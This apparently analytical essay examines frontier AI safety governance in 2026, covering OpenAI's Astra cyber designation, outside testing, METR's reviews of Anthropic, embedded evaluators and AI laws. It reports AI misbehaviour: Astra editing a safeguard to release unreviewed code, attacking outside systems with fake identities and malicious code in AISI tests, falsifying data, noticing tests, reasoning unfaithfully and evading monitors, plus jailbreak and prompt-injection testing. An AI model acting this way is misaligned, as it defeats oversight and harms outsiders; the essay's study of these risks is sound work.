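The first version of the Critical definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts describe success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular found no successful exploits against the targets it considered fully hardened. The results may differ because of the targets, the time allowed or the meaning of "hardened". OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the definition's wording to avoid the designation, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

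The definition covers only one field. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement.

In another test, Astra was given 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software used in OpenAI's internal systems. It broke into 10 of them, compared with one for Sol. OpenAI says its defences do not depend on any of this software alone, because further barriers surround it. But those barriers matter much more when a model can break into almost half of such components.

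### How OpenAI judged the safeguards

OpenAI's framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a public launch. The company's Safety Advisory Group advised that Astra's safeguards would do so, and its leaders made the decision to launch. Both the group and the leaders relied on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of it.

The summary names three catastrophes to prevent: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It does not estimate how likely any of them remained after the safeguards. OpenAI also published no numerical threshold for Astra to meet, so "sufficiently" was a judgement about the evidence as a whole.

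For misuse, the evidence was mainly higher refusal rates and searches for jailbreaks. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of this search used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. A state agency could easily afford that, but an outside attacker would learn less from each attempt because OpenAI's search could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies.

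OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, while it was still running a new round of these attacks. A serious finding could still have changed the decision.

The second danger was that Astra would do harm on its own initiative. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, or about 630 per million, and by Sol in 73. In one case, a safeguard blocked Astra from releasing unreviewed code, and Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception. OpenAI found no flagged case that looked like part of a wider plan.

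Astra's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the cases in which either model's outputs mentioned this and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. Stated awareness of testing therefore does not explain the improvement, although unstated awareness might.

That possibility matters because OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's. The company was still confident enough to release Astra because it respected restrictions more often. The safeguard against the model's own actions therefore depended more on its good behaviour, which had become harder to check.

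The agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run. Monitors caught it, but at least one barrier that OpenAI had considered good enough to resume training had failed.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI had also reorganised the staff responsible for such assessments, although the extent of the reorganisation is disputed. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported on 11 July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. That team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

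OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August. Both sides agree that senior staff were separately responsible for each field, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still existed.

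If the reported date is right, OpenAI flagged Astra about a week after the change, so the new arrangement did not prevent it from doing so. The greater risk is that separate groups miss dangers that involve more than one field, such as a hacking ability that weakens the safeguards in other fields. Jain may have been responsible for noticing these dangers, but it is unclear from the public account how much of the work was done within one group.

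### What ordinary users received

The version of Astra most people can use refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including writing code that demonstrates an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to those capabilities, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

In tests of legitimate defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Users therefore have to pass vetting to get most of the useful and dangerous capability. OpenAI also requires individual members of the programme to turn on stronger account security.

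The restriction also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would block some legitimate work, at a time when businesses face more attacks that use AI. The monitors can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra's own behaviour to cover customers' use of tools. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each action, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests through OpenAI's API contain nothing that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can flag these requests but cannot reconstruct their full history or automatically pause the conversation.

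### What outside testers found

The most troubling result came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It put Astra in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the test in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included inventing identities to win developers' trust and slipping malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

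If those rates applied to a real test with 20,000 agents, about 2,400 would attack outsiders under the vaguer instructions and about 80 under the stricter ones. The rates might not hold in a real test, because Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behavior. But as AISI pointed out, other companies' models had already attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were in a simulation.

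OpenAI's simulated repeat of the July incident had found no such attempts by Astra. The two tests used different temptations, and Astra resisted the one that resembled a failure OpenAI already knew about. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warning that a result of zero does not show that a model will behave well in other situations.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not treat this as substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned, because the testing time was short and Astra often mentioned that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned this in about half of its samples.

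AISI also measured how much Astra can do without writing down its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. It estimated a time horizon of about 31 minutes on mathematics problems, up from less than 4 for Sol, though some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a study by a separate group, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the older GPT-5.5. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent. This was an important question to leave open at launch, because OpenAI's own tests had shown that Astra sometimes could when told to.

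Astra did better when Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could hijack it. With Astra's safeguards on, the attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. Such resistance matters for a model with Astra's abilities because an attacker without an account could try to take over a trusted user's agent.

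None of these tests can show that the safeguards are sufficient against rare catastrophes, and neither can an uneventful period after release. If catastrophic safeguard failures occurred at a constant rate, three months without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as about one a month.

### The price and length of the hold

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the hold affected work that made models more capable more than it affected safety work. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the designation.

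The hold lasted 27 days from the first public warning to the release, which shows only that OpenAI was willing to wait at least that long. Suppose each week of delay cost the company $100 million, and it expected that releasing too early would cost it $450 million. It would accept a hold of four weeks but not one of six. If the safeguards were ready in the fourth week, outsiders couldn't tell from the length of the hold whether the company would have waited a year.

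A company's leaders could also judge safeguards sufficient because they no longer want to delay a release. The evidence on Astra does not show that this happened, and the improvements over Sol were large. But the same leaders decided both how long to wait and whether the safeguards were good enough. On 7 August, OpenAI listed the controls it was adding but not the test results it would require before release. If it had published those requirements in advance, outsiders could have checked on 3 September whether Astra had met them.

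## Who checks the company's own assessment

The people who judged Astra safe enough to release worked for the company that wanted to release it. The earlier links have the same weakness, because the company also sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether to wait. Outside reviewers would have to establish that the company ran its tests well, that its conclusion follows from the results, and that it did what it said it would.

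Reviewing a company's tests, its conclusions and its conduct takes different kinds of evidence. A published score doesn't show how hard the testers tried, so a reviewer of the tests needs transcripts and time with the model. A reviewer of the conclusion needs the whole argument, including the parts the company withholds from the public. Conduct is the hardest to check, because a promise to monitor every training run doesn't show whether the company did so. A reviewer of conduct needs internal records and staff who are free to talk.

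### Grading the documents

Outsiders can grade a framework without the company's help because the text is public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks, so a company can dispute a specific one.

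Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, which suggests that lack of knowledge explains only part of the low scores.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
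| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks, which a list of thresholds is bound to miss. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, who are common in other dangerous industries and cost little compared with training a model.

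Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. Anthropic's log links to a marked-up comparison for each of its smaller revisions since May 2025. It has no such link for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the pause commitment, although Anthropic explained that change in a separate post.

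The main limit of the marks is that they measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a company could raise its mark by adding a few paragraphs and changing nothing else. The marks also compare a field a few years old with industries that have had decades of practice, as the study acknowledges, and several of the frameworks have changed since.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

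Anyone reviewing a company's conduct needs its cooperation, and the terms vary from review to review even when the company and the reviewer are the same. The table compares three of METR's autumn 2026 reviews of Anthropic's work.

| Subject and date | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release, 1 September | Mainly benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and earlier research | Could review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |
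| Misaligned models in the August Risk Report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Automated research in the August Risk Report, 5 November | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after seeing its comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not interfere with this review, but readers see only the reviews that a company lets through. If a company vetoed one review in five, the reviewers who wrote the other four could still truthfully report no interference. Announcing each review when it starts would expose a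 veto, because people would notice that the result never appeared.

For the November review, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

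The access exposed a gap between what Anthropic believed and what it published. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was literally accurate, but it didn't show how close the company was to its threshold, which is a doubling.

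METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

### The argument over the redacted evidence

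Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since details of how to speed up AI research could bring forward the danger that the review was about. But the redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would help other developers.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.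 He argued that commercial sensitivity can justify not publishing material but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence.

Byrne's argument is stronger, since Anthropic has already trusted one outside organisation with the material. But each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers did not access anything sensitive. Letting committee members read the report on Anthropic's premises, without keeping copies, would reduce that risk.

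Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods as well as their verdicts. Outside scientists will always have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence and methods also lets others tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company.

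The published part of METR's evidence shows why publication is useful. METR's main statistical estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the method, and may reasonably be less confident in it than METR.

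### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It can watch a model during training, follow decisions about the model and talk to the people involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't check those.

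Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team has six people, with desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions.

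Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate or depend on them. METR comes close to meeting this standard financially, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic could refuse next time.

Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, is further from the standard because Anthropic is paying it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also sells help with adopting AI, so it has a second reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government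 funding would be better. Until such funding exists, the only alternative to an evaluator paid by the company may be no evaluator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

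One of Apollo's terms makes it especially difficult to check OpenAI's conduct. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs are incomplete and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also restricts the use of information from staff, who are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own procedures.

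Evaluators also disagree about what they should do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Cotra, of METR, thinks companies' present claims are too vague for this and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Apollo's approach gives a clearer verdict but can miss a danger that the company's claims leave out. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports Cotra's view, because it differed from OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, which few lists of safety claims would have covered.

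Government testers don't need a company's money, and one of them, Britain's AISI, found the most troubling result about Astra. But the company still decides how much access and time they get, and AISI's time with Astra was too short for an important test of monitor evasion.

### Anthropic's Trust and its staff

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a limited role in choosing reviewers. Version 3.0 of the company's policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review of its Risk Reports, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In April, Anthropic strengthened this commitment by letting the Trust request a review and requiring its approval of the reviewer. The company must also brief the Trust regularly.

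Approval matters because a company that can choose its reviewer freely can pick the one most favourable to it. Suppose three honest reviewers would each, independently, wrongly accept a weak report 30% of the time. If the company hires one at random, a weak report has a 30% chance of passing. If it can learn all three reviewers' views before hiring the most favourable, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The Trust can refuse a reviewer it considers too lenient, but it depends on Anthropic to propose a better one.

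Employees can see things that neither the Trust nor a visiting reviewer would know to ask about. Anthropic has a policy that lets them report breaches of its framework and protects them from retaliation for doing so. In early 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because an engineer who sees a skipped check may not know whether the framework required it. The policy helps the company find its own mistakes, but outsiders benefit only if someone makes the problem public.

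### The record of compliance

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements. The three-day delay in testing was the least important. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic had replaced the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, and in one field it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer.

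Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the models of 2024, but missing elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the company's own results were a poor guide to how much the omission mattered. In three of the cases, the remedy included changing the policy. The company also promised to track compliance better.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse, in which 133 million contractor chats had run without its bioweapon filters. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and retrospectively raised an earlier risk rating because of it. Anthropic had a model scan the logs it still held, and its staff checked 62 flagged conversations and found none that gave an attacker usable help.

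Anthropic's February Risk Report had not covered the contractor system, so even a perfect review of the report's argument would have missed the gap. To find it, someone had to compare the list of places where the filters should have been running with the places where they were actually running. An embedded evaluator or an internal auditor could do that.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports but now values them because they contain alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers of a self-assessment can't check. Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. It could search more material than any visiting reviewer, but it was Anthropic's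 own product.

OpenAI's best-known compliance dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which California law now requires it to follow. The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law* reports OpenAI's reply that the model had not needed them.

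The framework gives OpenAI's position some support, because its provisions on models escaping control focus on models that combine High cyber ability with long periods of independent work. But if a rule applies only to that combination, its wording should make that clear. Better testing could not settle the dispute while the two sides disagree about what the rule requires. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, so for now OpenAI largely decides what its own promise means.

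### After a bad finding

A reviewer that depends on a company is more informative when it criticises than when it approves. Suppose half of all risk reports are sound, and such a reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the weak ones. An approved report would have a 61% chance of being sound, while a rejected one would have an 89% chance of being weak. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report therefore deserves more weight than a similarly confident endorsement would, though METR has shown more independence than the reviewer in this example.

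Criticism also has to lead to changes. METR found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then published a review and an update, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update. The revision would make the report more accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covered, had been in use since February. METR had no power to restrict the model, and a better-argued report would not have made the model safer.

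A company could give such findings more force by promising not to expand a model's use until it has publicly answered the reviewer's main objections. The company would still make the final decision, so an unreasonable reviewer could not block a model indefinitely, but the company would have to explain its decision before the release rather than months afterwards. The reviewer would also have to start during training, because no company is likely to wait 113 days, which is how long it would have had to wait for METR's review of the July models.

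## What one company's restraint achieves while others continue

Outside reviewers can make a company more careful, but its decisions still cover only its own models. If it holds one back while other developers carry on, the effect on the world's risk has three parts:

Net reduction in risk = R − D + I

R is the risk the company removes by holding back its own model. D is the risk added when users, staff or the technical lead move to less careful rivals. I is the risk removed because holding back influences other developers, and it can be negative if a rival sees an opportunity and speeds up. Karnofsky relied mostly on D when he defended the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. His argument is valid, but whether it justifies going ahead depends on the sizes of R, D and I.

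### A hold that helps and a hold that backfires

In a hypothetical case, a company delays a model for three months, which prevents 100 expected deaths. A fifth of the use the model would have had goes to a rival with weaker safeguards, where the same use is 1.5 times as dangerous, and this adds 30 expected deaths (0.2 × 1.5 × 100). The company also loses some researchers and part of its lead, which adds another 10. One competitor copies the safeguard the model was missing, which prevents 15. On balance, the delay prevents 75 expected deaths (100 − 30 − 10 + 15).

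If 60% of the use instead moves to the rival, and the rival is twice as dangerous, the switch adds 120 expected deaths. With everything else unchanged, the hold results in 15 more expected deaths overall (100 − 120 − 10 + 15 = −15 lives saved).

Leaving aside effects on staff, lead and influence, a hold lowers risk only if the share of use that moves to a rival, multiplied by the rival's danger relative to the company's own, is less than one. If the rival is twice as dangerous, the hold raises risk when more than half the use moves. If the rival is equally careful, switching alone can't make the hold raise risk. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much more careful than its competitors, as most companies would like to believe they are.

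Customers can switch to other models during a hold. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that by August open-weight models, which anyone can download, could do many of the coding tasks that had been so lucrative for Anthropic. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. These figures don't show how many customers leave during a hold of a few weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge a competitive disadvantage.

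The lead is harder to value because it also has a downside. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leader's progress speeds up its rivals, a hold may slow them too, and that benefit belongs in I. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards. He doesn't think the safeguards justify the race, because he considers even Anthropic's badly inadequate.

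### Why misuse and accidents give different answers

Unlike ordinary customers, attackers choose whichever model will help them most, so the risk of misuse depends mainly on the least guarded capable model. A company's release adds to that risk only to the extent that its model helps attackers more than the least guarded one already does.

In the earlier example of ten would-be attackers, a model raised each one's chance of killing 10,000 people from 0.1% to 1.1%, adding 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the attackers can already download a model that raises their chance to 0.9%, holding back the better one prevents only 200 of those deaths (10 × 0.002 × 10,000). If the downloadable model is just as good, the hold prevents none, though it also adds hardly any misuse because the attackers never needed the company's model. A hold can therefore prevent a great deal of misuse when no other developer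 has a comparable model, but almost none otherwise.

Models without safeguards can already be used to do real damage through hacking. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Stricter filters at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented this work. An older version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

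Accidents are different because each company's risk adds to everyone else's, as in the earlier example of two models that might escape. A company that stops removes its own share, however capable its rivals' models are. If that share is a 1% chance of disaster and a rival's is an independent 2%, the rival would have to become about 50% more dangerous to cancel the gain, for example by cutting its own testing to take advantage of the first company's restraint.

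An accident at one AI company could also harm people outside it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that avoids causing such an accident helps everyone, even if no other company follows its example.

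If a company pauses training and then resumes it unchanged, the pause only postpones any accident. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though that figure doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

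### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models matter most for misuse because, as with stolen models, no company's filters apply to them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. Epoch AI measures the gap in general capabilities with its own index. It also measures the gap in hacking separately, as does Britain's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

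| Measurement in 2026 | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

One company's misuse safeguards add little protection at a given level of ability once a comparable unguarded model is available. If that happens after six and a half months, the safeguards in the example can prevent at most about 540 of the 1,000 deaths expected in the first year. The company's next model may again be more capable than any unguarded one, so in practice the safeguards delay attackers' access to each new level of ability by a few months.

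Those months are useful if defenders can act during them. Software makers can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, which is the argument for giving a hacking model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. New vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer, so the same head start is less useful in biology.

The lag also varies over time. After two quiet months for Chinese developers, Kimi K3.1 Pro was expected to cut the gap on one widely used index from 12 points to 3, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. A company that planned around the average lag could lose most of its lead with a single release.

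A hold could also delay the followers if they depend on the leaders. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer cannot easily distil a model that nobody outside the company can use, so copying would have to wait for its release. 佘 replies that K3.1 Pro improved even after the Americans had strengthened their defences against distillation. That shows distillation isn't the only source of progress, but not how much it helps.

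### What rivals copied

Influence could outweigh everything else in the formula, because one good safeguard adopted by ten companies protects far more people than the same safeguard at one. The history of the frameworks is encouraging. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed within eight months of Anthropic's, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. Anthropic says some companies have also built filters similar to its own against biological weapons.

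It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. METR was also promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Sixteen companies later made a joint promise in Seoul. Companies also copied the form of the frameworks more readily than the substance. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks low marks, and FAR.AI found two leading models cheap to jailbreak more than a year after Anthropic had introduced its filters.

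Recruitment is one way good practice spreads. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, he says. If he is right, caution attracts some staff, so the formula should not assume that a careful company always loses them. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits value.

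Embedded evaluators are a clearer recent case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive followed the same month. OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in, but the speed and similarity make it likely that Anthropic's move contributed.

At least one open-weight developer also appears to have shown restraint. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before the planned release of the model's weights. Moonshot may have been following the example of American companies, responding to government pressure or acting on its own judgement. The safeguard is fragile, because further training may restore some of the ability Moonshot removed.

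Weakened commitments can spread in the same way, as GovAI feared after Anthropic's February rewrite. A company has less reason to promise to pause after seeing the most safety-minded developer drop its own promise.

### What the laws make binding

Influence is most durable when it becomes law, because a law also binds companies that were never persuaded. Anthropic says the frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice.

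| Law | What a covered company must do | What it still decides itself | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Its thresholds, its safeguards and when to hold | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
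| EU AI Act, enforceable against these companies since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Largely how to do so and how much remaining risk to accept | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must explain how they set thresholds and judge safeguards, but the law doesn't specify what the thresholds or safeguards should be. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk and requires regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, so it covers part of the period before release.

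A company can legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is better than requiring no explanation, but the explanation can come after the change. The year's notice discussed earlier would stop a company from dropping a rule just as the rule was about to constrain it. The fine is also too small to make a costly promise credible. In the example where a company saved $300 million by breaking a promise to hold, a $1 million fine would offset a third of one percent of the gain.

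New York's legislators originally went further. The bill they passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's paperwork. The final version dropped this ban and moved closer to California's law.

The EU's law requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This puts a duty to hold back into a document that regulators can use. But signatories also propose the criteria for "acceptable", so they still make the hardest judgement unless the European Commission challenges it.

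These laws have already changed what companies write. OpenAI's compliance document, published in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation, for which the company's Preparedness Framework sets no threshold. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and describes the new document as applying that framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties.

The EU's fines are also large enough to matter. For a company with $65 billion in annual turnover, roughly the annualised revenue that Cloutier and colleagues give for Anthropic, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.95 billion. If breaking a promise saved the company $300 million, the expected fine would exceed the saving as long as the chance of paying the maximum was above about 15%.

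### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. VandeHei and Allen (2026) overlooked the lawsuit when they wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on 2 December that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" since Amodei's September essay. The state's allegation goes beyond whether OpenAI followed its own framework. If the state wins, companies will have reason to ask whether their safeguards are good enough, as well as whether they match the published framework.

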